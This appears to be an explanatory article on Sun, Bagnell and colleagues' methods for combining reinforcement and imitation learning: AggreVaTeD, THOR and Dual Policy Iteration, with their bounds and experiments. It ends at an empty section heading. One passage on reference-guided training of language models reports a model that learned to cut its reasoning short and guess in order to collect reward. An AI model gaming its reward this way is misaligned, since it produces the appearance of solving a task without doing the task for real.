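# J. Andrew Bagnell and Wen Sun on combining reinforcement learning and imitation learning

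## What does an expert give a learner that trial and error does not?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score, and changes its behaviour to score better. Imitation learning trains the program on an expert's behaviour instead. The expert may be a person, a planner that is too slow for everyday use, or another program with information that the learner will lack once it works alone. Trial and error can in principle find the best possible behaviour, but it often takes an enormous number of attempts. Imitation takes far fewer, but a program that only imitates is unlikely to outperform the expert.

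Wen Sun and J. Andrew Bagnell wrote a series of papers on combining reinforcement learning and imitation learning between 2017 and 2019, while Sun was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University and Bagnell was his adviser. Byron Boots, then at Georgia Tech, co-wrote all of them. The expert differs from paper to paper. *Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the learner can consult an expert with good cost estimates throughout training. Truncated Horizon Policy Search (THOR) deals with estimates that are wrong, Dual Policy Iteration (DPI) has the learner build its own expert, and Forward Adversarial Imitation Learning (FAIL) does without the expert's actions. Sun's thesis, *Towards Generalization and Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), has a chapter each on AggreVaTeD, FAIL and DPI, but none on THOR. Its premise is that "without any further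 assumptions, RL is hard", so progress has to come from extra assumptions or extra information. Bagnell was then also chief technology officer of Aurora, a self-driving vehicle company. Sun became an assistant professor at Cornell in July 2020, and his 2025 CV lists joint papers with Bagnell up to 2024.

### States, actions and costs

All of these papers describe a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the learner is in some state and picks an action, which incurs a cost and leads to a next state. The next state may be random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each action. The horizon, H, is the number of steps whose costs count.

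Suppose a warehouse robot must reach a shelf in two moves, starting with a choice between two aisles. Entering the left aisle costs 1, and the second move costs another 1. Entering the right aisle costs nothing, but the second move costs 5 because the robot has to go around a pallet. A robot that considers only the immediate cost turns right and incurs a total cost of 5 instead of 2.

The robot needs the cost-to-go, which is the total cost from a state onward if it takes a given action and a given policy makes all the choices after that. In the papers, Q\*(s, a) is the cost-to-go of taking action a in state s and then following the expert's policy. The star marks the expert, who need not be optimal. Here Q\* is 2 for turning left and 5 for turning right, so turning right has a disadvantage of 3, meaning it costs 3 more than doing what the expert would have done.

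A cost-to-go oracle is a function that returns these numbers, or estimates of them, during training. If no formula for them is known, the learner can get an unbiased estimate by taking the action, letting the expert act from then on, and adding up the resulting costs.

### Late feedback and unfamiliar states

A reinforcement learner starts without any of this. Sun notes that most practical successes of reinforcement learning rely on random exploration. Some methods pick a random action every so often. Others, such as the 1992 algorithm REINFORCE, draw every action from a randomised policy and then raise the probability of sequences that turned out well. This is tolerable when trials are easy to run in large numbers, as in a simulator or a video game. It works badly when feedback comes late, because the learner has nothing to reinforce until it succeeds by chance. If exactly one sequence of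 nine left-or-right choices earns a reward, a random policy finds it once in 512 attempts on average, and with twenty choices about once in a million.

An obvious way to use an expert is to record its actions and train the learner, by supervised learning, to choose the same action in the same state. But supervised learning assumes that the test data resemble the training data, and here the learner's own actions affect which states it encounters. A learner that errs independently on 1% of steps completes a hundred-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time. After its first mistake, it may be in a state the expert never visited, where the recordings offer no guidance and the 1% error rate no longer applies. For example, recordings of a driver who never leaves the lane don't show how to get back into it. This mismatch between the states in the training data and those the learner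 encounters is called covariate shift.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a fix called DAgger. The learner controls the system, sharing control with the expert at first, and the expert labels each state reached with the right action. DAgger adds these labels to the earlier ones, retrains the policy on all of them, and repeats. The training data therefore come to include the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to, along with the expert's actions for recovering from them. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart and on playing Super Mario Bros.

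DAgger still counts every departure from the expert as equally bad, whether the learner drifts slightly on an empty road or beside a cliff. In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2014) replaced the count of mismatches with the expert's cost-to-go and named the result AggreVaTe, for "aggregate values to imitate". At a random moment in each run, the learner tries an action, the expert takes over, and the learner records the cost of the rest of the run. It then trains on all the recorded costs together, which puts the most weight on avoiding high-cost mistakes.

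### How AggreVaTeD works

AggreVaTe has to solve a fresh optimisation problem over all its accumulated data in every round, which becomes slow when the policy is a large neural network. AggreVaTeD (the final D is for "differentiable") keeps the objective and replaces that step with a small gradient update. In round n, with current policy πₙ, the loss of a candidate policy π is

ℓₙ(π) = (1/H) Σₜ E[ Q\*ₜ(sₜ, a) ], with sₜ drawn by running πₙ and a drawn from π.

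The states come from the learner's own current behaviour, which deals with covariate shift. In each state, the candidate policy chooses one action, and the expert's cost-to-go measures the total cost of that action, including its later consequences.

If θ stands for the parameters of the policy, the gradient of this loss for a task with a finite list of actions is

∇ℓₙ(θ) = (1/H) Σₜ E[ Σₐ ∇π(a | sₜ; θ) · Q\*ₜ(sₜ, a) ],

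and the update moves θ a small step in the opposite direction. Probability shifts away from actions with a high cost-to-go and towards cheaper ones. When actions are continuous, such as the torque on a joint, nobody can sum over all of them, so the learner samples one action and multiplies the gradient of its log-probability by its cost-to-go. REINFORCE has the same form, except that it uses the cost that the learner itself went on to incur. Early in training that number mostly reflects how badly the learner plays the rest of the run. The expert's number is free of this.

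Sun and colleagues also give a natural gradient version, which measures a step by how much it changes the policy's behaviour rather than its parameters. In both versions the learner can subtract a baseline from Q\*, ideally the expert's expected cost from the current state. This makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average. The learner doesn't need to keep data from earlier rounds in memory.

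The guarantee goes back to AggreVaTe. Write μ(π) for the expected total cost of a policy and π\* for the expert. After N rounds, some policy π̂ among those the learner has produced satisfies

μ(π̂) ≤ μ(π\*) − ε + O(ln N / N),

where ε is the average loss of the expert over the N rounds minus the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. It cannot be negative. The last term shrinks towards zero, so the learner at least matches the expert in the long run. If there are states where some other action followed by the expert's usual play would be cheaper than what the expert does, ε is positive and the learner beats the expert. This only credits improvements of one step at a time, a restriction that THOR later set out to loosen for experts whose values are wrong.

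The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex in the policy, that the set of available policies is convex and contains the expert, and that the learner uses follow-the-leader, an update that re-optimises over all past rounds. A neural network breaks the convexity condition because the loss is not convex in its parameters. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only convergence to a local optimum for such flexible policies. The evidence that the networks in their experiments match the expert is therefore empirical.

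### The binary tree

The same paper quantifies the value of the expert using a deliberately simple task. The learner starts at the root of a binary tree and goes left or right at every node until it reaches a leaf. Only the leaves have costs, each drawn at random from that leaf's own distribution. A tree of depth 10 has S = 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 states, of which 512 are leaves, and each episode takes nine choices. The learner is judged by its regret, which is its expected cost minus that of the best policy, added up over N episodes.

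For a reinforcement learner, each leaf is like a separate slot machine. A visit gives only a noisy reading of that leaf and no information about the others. Known results on slot-machine problems imply that any reinforcement learning algorithm has worst-case regret of at least order √(SN).

With exact values from an optimal expert, the learner can compare Q\* for left and right at the root. If left is better, the best leaf lies on the left, and the learner can rule out the 511 states on the right without visiting any. The same comparison at the next node rules out 255 more. The learner consults the expert only at states it passes through, so in the worst case it learns one more correct turn per episode. Sun and colleagues prove that it knows the whole path after at most nine episodes. Its regret is of order ln S and stops growing after that.

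With S = 1,023, ln S is about 7. Over 10,000 episodes, √(SN) is about 3,200. Both figures omit constants, so their ratio is not an exact speed-up. The growth rates are more informative. Going from depth 10 to 20 doubles ln S but raises √S from 32 to 1,024.

The guarantee is weaker when the expert's values are noisy, for example when the learner estimates them from a few runs. One unlucky estimate could make the learner discard the half of the tree that contains the best leaf, so it has to shift its probabilities gradually. Sun and colleagues prove a regret bound of order ln S · (√(N ln S) + √(N ln(2/δ))), which holds with probability 1 − δ. The advantage over reinforcement learning is still exponential, but it only shows in fairly big trees. With δ = 0.05 and constants again left out, the bound at depth 10 is about 32√N, practically the same as the reinforcement learner's. At depth 20 it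 is about 78√N, compared with 1,024√N for the reinforcement learner.

In the noiseless case, an oracle with exact optimal values has already solved the problem. The theorem measures how much the oracle's information helps a learner, but not the work needed to obtain it. The comparison is useful when that information is already available, as in the parsing task below, where the training data include the correct answers.

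For general tasks with A actions per state, the advantage is smaller. The regret bound for AggreVaTeD with tabular policies and noisy values is of order H·Q_max·√(S N ln A), where Q_max is the expert's largest cost-to-go, which Sun and colleagues assume does not grow with H. A leading reinforcement learning algorithm of the time had a bound larger by a factor of roughly √(HAS). Both are upper bounds, so the gap between them may not reflect the difference in actual performance. Sun and colleagues also show that, for one-step tasks, no imitation learner working from noisy values can improve on the dependence on S, A and N.

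### Experiments

The experiments measure reward, so higher is better, and report the best policy found so far, in line with a guarantee of only one good policy somewhere in the sequence. Two of the tasks are classic control problems: balancing a pole on a cart (Cart-pole) and swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot). The expert for both was a deep Q-network, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to estimate action values, which supplied Q\*. The learner was a small network with 16 hidden units. Trained with natural gradients, it ended with an average reward over ten trials that was 25% above the expert's on Cart-pole and 5.8% above on Acrobot.

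Acrobot also shows the problem of late feedback. A randomly initialised policy almost never collects any reward within 200 steps, and the reinforcement learning baselines failed to improve at all in 6 out of 10 trials. In a harder variant, the learner received only the positions of the links, while the expert received the full state. AggreVaTeD with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of past observations, reached 92% of the expert's performance, while the reinforcement learning methods made no progress.

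Walker and Hopper are simulated legged robots with continuous controls. Their experts were trained with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update may move the policy. TRPO is also the reinforcement learning method used for comparison in the later papers. On these robots, the learner began by copying 50 expert demonstrations. It reached 97% of the expert's performance on Hopper. On Walker it exceeded the expert by 13.7% in the published paper, compared with 5.4% in Sun and colleagues' March 2017 preprint. Only the published version used a baseline to reduce noise in the gradient on these two robots, which probably explains at least part of the difference.

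AggreVaTeD improved much faster than the reinforcement learners over the 100 rounds shown, although Sun, Bagnell and their coauthors expect reinforcement learning to catch up eventually. The experts in all four tasks were themselves trained with reinforcement learning. The learning curves leave out the trials used to train them, so they show how quickly a learner can benefit from an expert that already exists.

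The last experiment is closer to a case where the expert comes free. The task is to read handwritten algebra from images and work out which symbol depends on which. The data are 400 sets of equations, 80% of them for training, and the correct dependencies in the training set act as the expert. The score is the share of symbols that the program attaches to the right parent. These are the results with ordinary gradients, for a recurrent network and for a reactive policy, meaning a network that maps the current observation straight to an action:

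| Training method | Recurrent network | Reactive policy |
|---|---|---|
| AggreVaTeD | 0.924 | 0.851 |
| Copying the expert, then reinforcement learning | 0.826 | 0.386 |
| Copying the expert | 0.813 | 0.325 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0.256 | 0.227 |

DAgger scored 0.832 on the same task in earlier work, but with a kernel support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, instead of a neural network. The gap between that score and AggreVaTeD's 0.924 therefore combines the effects of the training method and the type of model, and the reported spread on the 0.924 is ±0.10. The comparisons within each column are cleaner. With the reactive policy, which has no memory, copying the expert scores 0.325, while AggreVaTeD scores 0.851 with the same expert.

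## How far ahead must a learner plan when the expert's cost estimates are wrong?

AggreVaTeD judges each action by the expert's cost-to-go, so its performance depends on how accurate those estimates are. In practice they are often rough, for example when the learner has to infer them from recorded demonstrations. In *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018) proposed a method called THOR, in which the learner counts real costs for k steps and uses the expert's estimate only for later costs.

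In the warehouse robot example, the first move costs 1 to the left and 0 to the right, and the true remaining cost is then 1 in the left aisle and 5 in the right. If the oracle estimates those remaining costs as 4 and 2, a robot that looks one step ahead compares 1 + 4 = 5 for left with 0 + 2 = 2 for right, and wrongly turns right. If it looks two steps ahead, it compares the true totals of 2 and 5, so the bad estimates no longer affect its choice.

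### Shaping the cost and cutting the horizon

THOR's theory covers tasks with no fixed end. Each step's cost counts γ times as much as the previous step's, where γ, the discount factor, is below one. A cost of 1 at every step, starting now, then adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9.

Write V̂(s) for the oracle's estimate of the expert's cost-to-go from state s. THOR first replaces the cost c(s, a) of each step with

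c′(s, a) = c(s, a) + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s),

where s′ is the next state. Moving to a state with a lower estimate now brings an immediate saving, so the learner gets feedback long before the task is over. This is cost shaping. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that it leaves the optimal policy over the full horizon unchanged, whatever function of the state takes the place of V̂.

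The second change is to minimise the shaped cost over k steps only. When the learner adds up the discounted shaped costs, the estimate for the second state appears once with a plus sign, from the first step, and once with a minus sign, from the second step. The two cancel, and so do the estimates for all the other states in between. What remains is

c₁ + γc₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹cₖ + γᵏV̂(sₖ₊₁) − V̂(s₁).

The last term is fixed before the learner acts. The rest is k steps of real cost plus the oracle's estimate of all later cost. When k = 1, the whole expression is the disadvantage of a single action, which AggreVaTeD minimises. As k goes to infinity, the weight γᵏ on the estimate shrinks to zero, and the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

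In training, the learner runs its current policy and shapes the recorded costs. For each action, it estimates how the shaped cost over the next k steps compares with what the policy usually incurs from that state. It then takes a gradient step that makes the higher-cost actions less likely. Each shaped cost counts against only the k most recent actions, whereas a standard policy gradient counts it against every action so far in the run. The shorter window makes the gradient less noisy but leaves the learner more dependent on V̂.

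### Two theorems about the oracle's error

Let V_opt(s) be the lowest cost-to-go that any policy can achieve from s, and let ε be the size of the gap between V̂ and V_opt. Poor decisions by the expert and errors in the oracle's estimate of the expert's cost-to-go can both contribute to ε.

The first theorem is a lower bound for one-step greed. There is a task, and an oracle with error ε, for which the policy that minimises the one-step shaped cost does worse than the optimal policy by at least the order of γε/(1 − γ). The second is an upper bound for longer lookahead. If a policy minimises the k-step shaped cost from every state, its total cost exceeds the optimum by at most

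2γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ).

The proof compares the learner's k-step plan with the optimal policy's first k steps. Using V̂ instead of V_opt at the end of each changes its estimated cost by at most γᵏε, so the learner's choice can be worse by at most 2γᵏε. The same loss can recur every k steps, discounted by a further factor of γᵏ each time, and the bound is the sum of these losses. With γ = 0.9, it is 18ε at k = 1, about 2.9ε at k = 5 and 1.07ε at k = 10.

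Sun and colleagues subtract one theorem's bound from the other's and conclude that k-step planning beats one-step greedy planning by at least the difference. This doesn't hold in general, because the lower bound comes from one specially built task, while the upper bound applies to all tasks. Where one-step greedy planning already works, a larger k gains nothing and makes the learning problem harder. A large ε also doesn't always lead to worse decisions. Adding 100 to every estimate makes ε large but changes no decision, because only the differences between states matter.

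### The example behind the lower bound

The special task has two rows of states. At every step the learner moves to the next state in either the upper or the lower row. Each upper state has a cost of 0 and each lower state has a cost of 1. The learner starts in the upper row, so the best policy stays there and has a total cost of 0.

The true values of V_opt are 0 in the upper row and 1 in the lower row, but the oracle estimates them as 0.5 + δ and 0.5 − δ, for a small positive δ. Every estimate is therefore off by ε = 0.5 + δ, just enough to reverse the order of the rows. The greedy learner always picks the lower state, so its total loss is γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which is 9 at γ = 0.9. As δ shrinks, ε approaches 0.5 and the loss approaches 18ε, the most that the upper bound allows at k = 1.

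The oracle's estimates in this example couldn't be any expert's true costs. Being in a lower state costs 1, so every policy has a cost-to-go of at least 1 there, about twice the oracle's estimate. The example is therefore about bad estimates. It doesn't show how much a learner loses when it has accurate values from a mediocre expert. In that case, acting greedily one step ahead does at least as well as the expert.

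The example also exposes a problem with the second theorem. With k = 2, the best plan from any upper state is "upper, then lower", which incurs no cost for two steps and finishes where the oracle's estimate is lowest. The second state on this route is also an upper state, where the original plan has the learner go down but a new plan would have it stay up. A policy with one rule per state cannot do both, so no policy in this example minimises the k-step cost from every state at once. Sun and colleagues assume that such a policy exists, and suggest that a table with a separate entry for each state is rich enough to represent it.

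The proof does hold for a learner that carries out all k steps of its plan before making a new one. Here that learner alternates between the rows and incurs a cost of γ²/(1 − γ²), about 4.26, which is again the most the bound allows as δ shrinks.

Many planners instead carry out only the first action and then plan again. In this example that works perfectly, because the first action is always "upper" and the cost is 0. The general guarantee is weaker, however. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the first action of a k-step plan is the same as a one-step greedy choice with a better estimate, one that already includes k − 1 steps of planning. Each of those steps shrinks the error by a factor of γ, so the better estimate is wrong by at most γᵏ⁻¹ε. Putting this into the one-step bound gives 2γᵏε/(1 − γ). These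 are the two ceilings at γ = 0.9:

| Steps planned (k) | Carry out all k steps, then replan | Replan after every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18ε | 18ε |
| 2 | 8.5ε | 16.2ε |
| 5 | 2.9ε | 11.8ε |
| 10 | 1.07ε | 7.0ε |

A learner that replans at every step relies on the faulty estimate k times as often as one that carries out each k-step plan in full. It has to look 28 steps ahead instead of 10 to lower its bound to 1.07ε. Efroni and colleagues warn against assuming that γᵏ can replace γ throughout older results. The factor 1/(1 − γ) also remains in the bound from *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018), where the learner re-estimates the values after each round of planning, with a fresh error of up to ε each time. With exact planning, the long-run bound is 2γᵏε/((1 − γ)(1 − γᵏ)), which at γ = 0.9 is 180ε for k = 1 and about 10.7ε for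 k = 10.

The practical version of THOR trains a single neural network, which neither commits to k-step plans nor replans as it acts, so neither bound covers it. It also updates the policy in small steps, which can make the policy worse when the target policy comes from multi-step planning. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a tightrope. A cautious policy stays off the rope, and a confident one walks across. A policy that mostly follows the cautious one but sometimes the confident one may climb up, hesitate and fall, which is worse than staying on the ground. They prove that when the new policy looks two or more steps ahead, the update is guaranteed to help on every task only if the new policy completely replaces the current one. When the new policy looks only one step ahead, mixing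 the two in any proportion is safe. THOR's gradient step is not exactly such a mixture, but it has no guarantee of steady improvement either.

### Experiments

Sun and colleagues tested THOR on seven simulated control tasks. To make an oracle, they trained an expert with TRPO, recorded its behaviour and fitted V̂ to the recordings. The learner then started from scratch, with V̂ as its only help from the expert. They ran every method with 25 random seeds, kept the recommended TRPO settings, and tuned only k.

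Mountain Car, Acrobot and a modified Cart-pole each have a few discrete actions and give no reward until the policy succeeds. On Acrobot, k > 1 did much better than k = 1. When Sun and colleagues cut the episodes to 200 steps, which makes accidental success rarer, every setting of k learned faster than TRPO, and k = 50 and k = 100 also ended with much better performance. On Mountain Car, k = 1 already performed well on average. Sun and colleagues report an advantage for k = 10 there, but it is in the mean plus one standard deviation, which also rises when results vary more between runs.

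The other four tasks have continuous controls: Hopper, Swimmer and sparse-reward versions of the single and double inverted pendulum. On these tasks, training with k = 1 achieved very little, and good performance required k to be about 20–30% of the full horizon. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the oracle's estimates, which are poor outside the small part of the large state space that the recordings cover. On the poster for *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, they add that for such problems the expert needs to be available during training to correct the estimates.

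These results fit the claim that worse oracles call for longer planning, but they don't test it directly. Sun and colleagues varied k but used only one oracle per task, and the continuous tasks differ from the discrete ones in many other ways. In a new application nobody would know ε, so the user would have to find k by trial. Each value tried would require another training run, and the learning curves don't include those runs.

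### Lowering the discount factor instead

A learner can also shorten its horizon by reducing the discount factor γ. Ng analysed this approach in his 2003 dissertation, which Sun and colleagues describe as perhaps the closest work to theirs. Reducing γ avoids the conflict between plans because a discounted problem is the same from every step, so one policy is optimal from every state.

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) developed the idea into a method called HuRL in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. In terms of costs, the learner uses the discount factor λγ, with λ between 0 and 1, and adds (1 − λ)γV̂(s′) to each step's cost to compensate for the lower weight on future costs. The learner is greedy over one step when λ = 0 and faces the original problem when λ = 1. In the two-row task, staying in the upper row becomes optimal when λ exceeds 2δ/(1 + 2δ), which is about 0.09 for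 δ = 0.05.

HuRL raises λ during training, so the guidance fades and the learner ends up optimising the true objective. THOR keeps k fixed, so any bias from the oracle remains. Cheng and colleagues also ask which errors do the most harm. They call an estimate improvable if, in every state, some action's immediate cost plus the discounted estimate for the next state is no higher than the estimate for the current state. The exact cost-to-go of any policy is improvable, however poor the policy. When an estimate is improvable, the bias depends only on errors in states that the optimal policy visits. The two-row oracle's estimate is not improvable, because even the best action from a lower state gives a total of about 1.45, which is higher than the estimate of about 0.5 for that state.

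The two sets of experiments disagree about shaping without a shorter horizon. Sun and colleagues found that THOR still beat TRPO on the continuous tasks when k equaled the full horizon, which amounts to shaping alone. Cheng and colleagues found that soft actor-critic, a different reinforcement learning algorithm, did worse with shaping alone than with the original reward. They suggest this is because the algorithm is sensitive to the scale of rewards and still has to estimate long-term consequences itself. HuRL learned faster than soft actor-critic on most of their simulated robot tasks, though the gain was minor on HalfCheetah and it may have settled on a worse solution on Swimmer. On Hopper, the best λ stayed near 0.95, which limits the effective horizon to 20 steps, and performance dropped when they set λ above 0.98.

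### Reference solutions for language models

Late feedback is also a problem for language models that learn to solve long problems by reinforcement learning. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, which the model may never get right on a hard problem. A worked reference solution can serve as the expert. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, compare several ways of using one. Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE) puts the beginning of the solution in the prompt, which leaves the model less to do. On-policy self-distillation shows the whole solution to a copy of the model, then trains the model to match the copy's predictions without seeing the solution itself. Their own method, progressive point matching, uses the solution only to set rewards, not as input to the model.

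The method starts with a list of the intermediate results in the reference solution, ending with the answer. Let φ(s) be the number of these points that an attempt has reached by state s. In open-ended problems another language model does the counting. The reward for each segment of the attempt is

r̂ = φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ).

Like the terms that cost shaping adds, this reward is the change in a function of the state, here with γ = 1 and rewards in place of costs. Its sum over an attempt also telescopes, leaving only the final count. The methods differ when an attempt fails. Proper shaping would remove all the intermediate credit at the end, so that a failure still totals zero. Progressive point matching keeps that credit, which gives the model something to learn from even when it never succeeds.

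The guarantee of Ng and colleagues therefore doesn't carry over. Suppose there are ten points. A policy that always reaches eight of them but never the answer earns 8, while a policy that solves the problem half the time and otherwise reaches no points earns only 5 on average. Fu and colleagues prove only that if some policy reaches the answer with certainty, the best policies are the same under both rewards. The result relies on counting every point as reached once the model gives the right answer, so that a model isn't penalized for finding a shorter route.

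They also checked how well φ estimates progress. They gave the model longer and longer beginnings of the reference solution and compared its success rate from each one with the average count at the end. The rank correlation was 0.856 when the counting model used the instructions they chose, and 0.768 when it used a standard rubric.

One test used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on artificial maths problems in which Fu and colleagues could set the length of the chain of dependent quantities. These are the success rates after 400 million training tokens (word fragments):

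| Training signal | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.684 | 0.084 | 0.091 |
| Likelihood of the reference solution (Verifree) | 0.828 | 0.126 | 0.098 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 0.283 | 0.102 | 0.078 |
| Progressive point matching, by segment | 0.652 | 0.415 | 0.191 |

Point matching had a large advantage on the longer problems but none on the short ones. In competition mathematics, its first-attempt success rate was higher than that of training on final answers alone on the 2025 HMMT problems (0.379 against 0.354) but lower on the 2025 AIME (0.535 against 0.560).

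Fu and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems that it had failed in all 16 attempts, with up to 8,000 tokens per attempt. Point matching beat POPE, the strongest alternative, when they tested the trained models with 16,000 tokens. Training with a limit of 4,000 tokens worked better than training with 8,000. With 8,000 tokens, the model sometimes reached the answer, and it learned to cut its reasoning short and guess. It never reached the answer with 4,000, so all of its reward came from the intermediate points.

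## Can a learner create its own expert by planning?

AggreVaTeD and THOR both need an external expert. A learner that can plan can create its own, because looking ahead usually leads to better decisions than acting immediately. A slow planner can act as the expert for a fast, reactive policy, and the improved policy can then guide the planner's next search. In *Dual Policy Iteration*, Sun, Gordon and colleagues (2018) analysed why this works and extended it to tasks whose dynamics the learner doesn't know in advance. They write π for the reactive policy, which is usually a neural network, and η for the planner. Only π is used after training.

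### Expert Iteration and AlphaGo Zero

Two game-playing systems from 2017 prompted the work. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced Expert Iteration and tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides with a chain of stones. The expert was Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates thousands of continuations from the current position and concentrates on the moves that have done best so far. A neural network learned to predict the search's choices, and the search used these predictions to decide which moves to explore first. This made the search stronger, and the network then learned from the stronger search.

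The network was trained to predict the share of the 10,000 simulations that went to each move. Anthony and colleagues compared this with training on only the move the search finally chose. Both networks mispredicted that move about equally often (47.7% and 47.0%), but the one trained on shares was about 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win roughly 57% of games between them. When two moves are about equally good, the search divides its simulations between them, so the network isn't penalised much for preferring either one.

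The network-guided search won 97% of its games against the plain version. Doubling the plain version's simulations raised its win rate to only 56%. After further rounds of training, the program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when each used 10,000 iterations per move.

DeepMind independently developed AlphaGo Zero, which applies the same loop to Go. Anthony and colleagues estimate that its training used 100,000 times as much computation. Its network learns to match the search's move probabilities and to predict the winner. AlphaGo Zero beat the earlier AlphaGo 100 games to 0 without using records of human games, according to *Solving NP-Hard Problems on Graphs with Extended AlphaGo Zero* (2019).

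### The objective and one round of training

DPI starts from the performance difference lemma, which Sham Kakade and John Langford used in 2002. Let J(π) be the expected total discounted cost of policy π, and let A^η(s, a) be the disadvantage of action a relative to η. For any two policies,

J(π) − J(η) = (1/(1 − γ)) · E[ A^η(s, a) ], with s and a drawn by running π.

The cost difference between two policies is the sum of the disadvantages π incurs along its own path. In the warehouse example, turning right has a disadvantage of 3 and the second move has none, so the sum is 3, which is the difference between 5 and 2.

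Sun and colleagues turn the lemma into a game in which π minimises the expected disadvantage and η maximises it:

min over π, max over η, of E[ A^η(s, a) ].

By the lemma, this quantity is (1 − γ)(J(π) − J(η)). Each side therefore does best by minimising its own cost, and the only equilibrium is for both to be the optimal policy. Finding the best η outright would be as hard as the original task, so DPI improves the two policies in turn and keeps each close to the current π. Round n has four steps:

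1. The learner runs πₙ and records each state, action and next state.
2. It fits a model of the dynamics to these records. The model only needs to be accurate where πₙ goes.
3. A planner uses the model to find the lowest-cost policy ηₙ within a trust region of size α around πₙ.
4. The learner chooses πₙ₊₁ to minimise the expected disadvantage relative to ηₙ in the states that πₙ visits, within a trust region of size β around πₙ.

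The theory measures both trust regions by total variation distance, averaged over the states that πₙ visits. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two policies assign to the same set of actions, and it ranges from 0 to 1. If a fixed optimal expert replaces the planner, the method becomes AggreVaTeD.

Kakade and Langford's method, conservative policy iteration, computes disadvantages relative to the current policy πₙ, without a planner. It then finds a policy π′ that does well by that measure and mixes a little of it into πₙ: πₙ₊₁ = (1 − β)πₙ + βπ′. DPI reduces to this method when α = 0, because the planner must then return πₙ.

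The two methods can rate the same action differently. In chess, a queen sacrifice works only if the right moves follow. If the current policy doesn't play those moves, the sacrifice has a low value under that policy, even though it has a high value under a planner that finds them.

### How much one round can gain

Let Δ(α) be the amount by which the best policy in the planner's trust region improves on πₙ. Let Aₙ be the average disadvantage of πₙ₊₁ relative to ηₙ in the states that πₙ visits, and let ε be the largest size of that disadvantage in any single state. The improvement theorem is

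J(πₙ₊₁) − J(πₙ) ≤ 2βε/(1 − γ)² − |Aₙ|/(1 − γ) − Δ(α).

The published statement omits the factor of 2 that appears in the proof. The first term is a penalty, because the learner picked its actions for the states that πₙ visits and the new policy will visit slightly different ones. The middle term is the gain from choosing better actions than the planner's. The last term is the gain from planning, which conservative policy iteration lacks.

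If the learner copies the planner exactly, Aₙ and ε are both zero and the learner gains Δ(α). A larger gain can be guaranteed only if β is below (1 − γ)/2, because |Aₙ| is never larger than ε. At γ = 0.99, this limit is 0.005.

The theorem also needs a condition that Sun and colleagues don't state. By writing −|Aₙ|, they assume that πₙ₊₁ does at least as well as the planner on the states in question. They reason that the learner could copy the planner if its policy class is rich enough. But the learner's trust region must also allow this, so β must be at least the planner's distance from πₙ, which can be up to α. When β = 0, the learner cannot change and gains nothing, yet the formula gives a gain of at least Δ(α). The proof supports a version with +Aₙ/(1 − γ) in place of the middle term. At β = 0, that term equals Δ(α) and the two cancel, which matches the learner's zero gain.

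### The cost of a learned model

The improvement theorem assumes that the planner actually achieves Δ(α), but a planner with an imperfect model may not. Let δ be the model's average error where πₙ goes, measured as the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. A second theorem gives

J(ηₙ) ≤ J(πₙ) − Δ(α) + O( γδ/(1 − γ) + γα/(1 − γ)² ).

More data or a richer class of models can reduce δ. The term in α remains even when δ is zero, because the planner may try actions and reach states that πₙ doesn't, and the model could be completely wrong there. In the proof this term is 8γα/(1 − γ)², which is 79,200α at γ = 0.99.

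A smaller α reduces the penalty, but it also reduces Δ(α). The proof's constants apply on a scale where the total costs of any two courses of action differ by at most 1. On that scale, the performance difference lemma limits the gain of any policy in the trust region to α/(1 − γ), or 100α at γ = 0.99. The penalty exceeds this limit whenever γ is above 1/9. So with the constant from its proof, the theorem cannot guarantee an improvement for any task with a horizon of practical length, however small α is.

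Planning with a learned model can still work. The theorem allows for a model that is useless just outside its data, but in a smooth physical system a local model stays roughly right for some distance beyond that data. Sun and colleagues call the quadratic dependence on the horizon an open problem and suggest methods that train models to predict several steps ahead.

A learner that improves every round may still stop at a poor policy. Suppose Δ(α) and |Aₙ| have both fallen to ξ or less. The planner's cost then exceeds the optimum by at most

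maxₛ [ d\*(s)/ρ₀(s) ] · ( ξ/(β(1 − γ)²) + ξ/(β(1 − γ)) ),

where d\*(s) is the discounted share of time that the optimal policy spends in state s and ρ₀(s) is the probability that a training run starts there. The class of policies must also be closed under mixing and able to pick the best action, by the planner's values, in every state that πₙ visits. If a robot always starts at the same door, the ratio is infinite for every other state on the optimal route, and the bound is empty. Starting some runs further along the route fixes this, for example if an expert can place the robot there. Conservative policy iteration needs the same condition.

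### The version they tested

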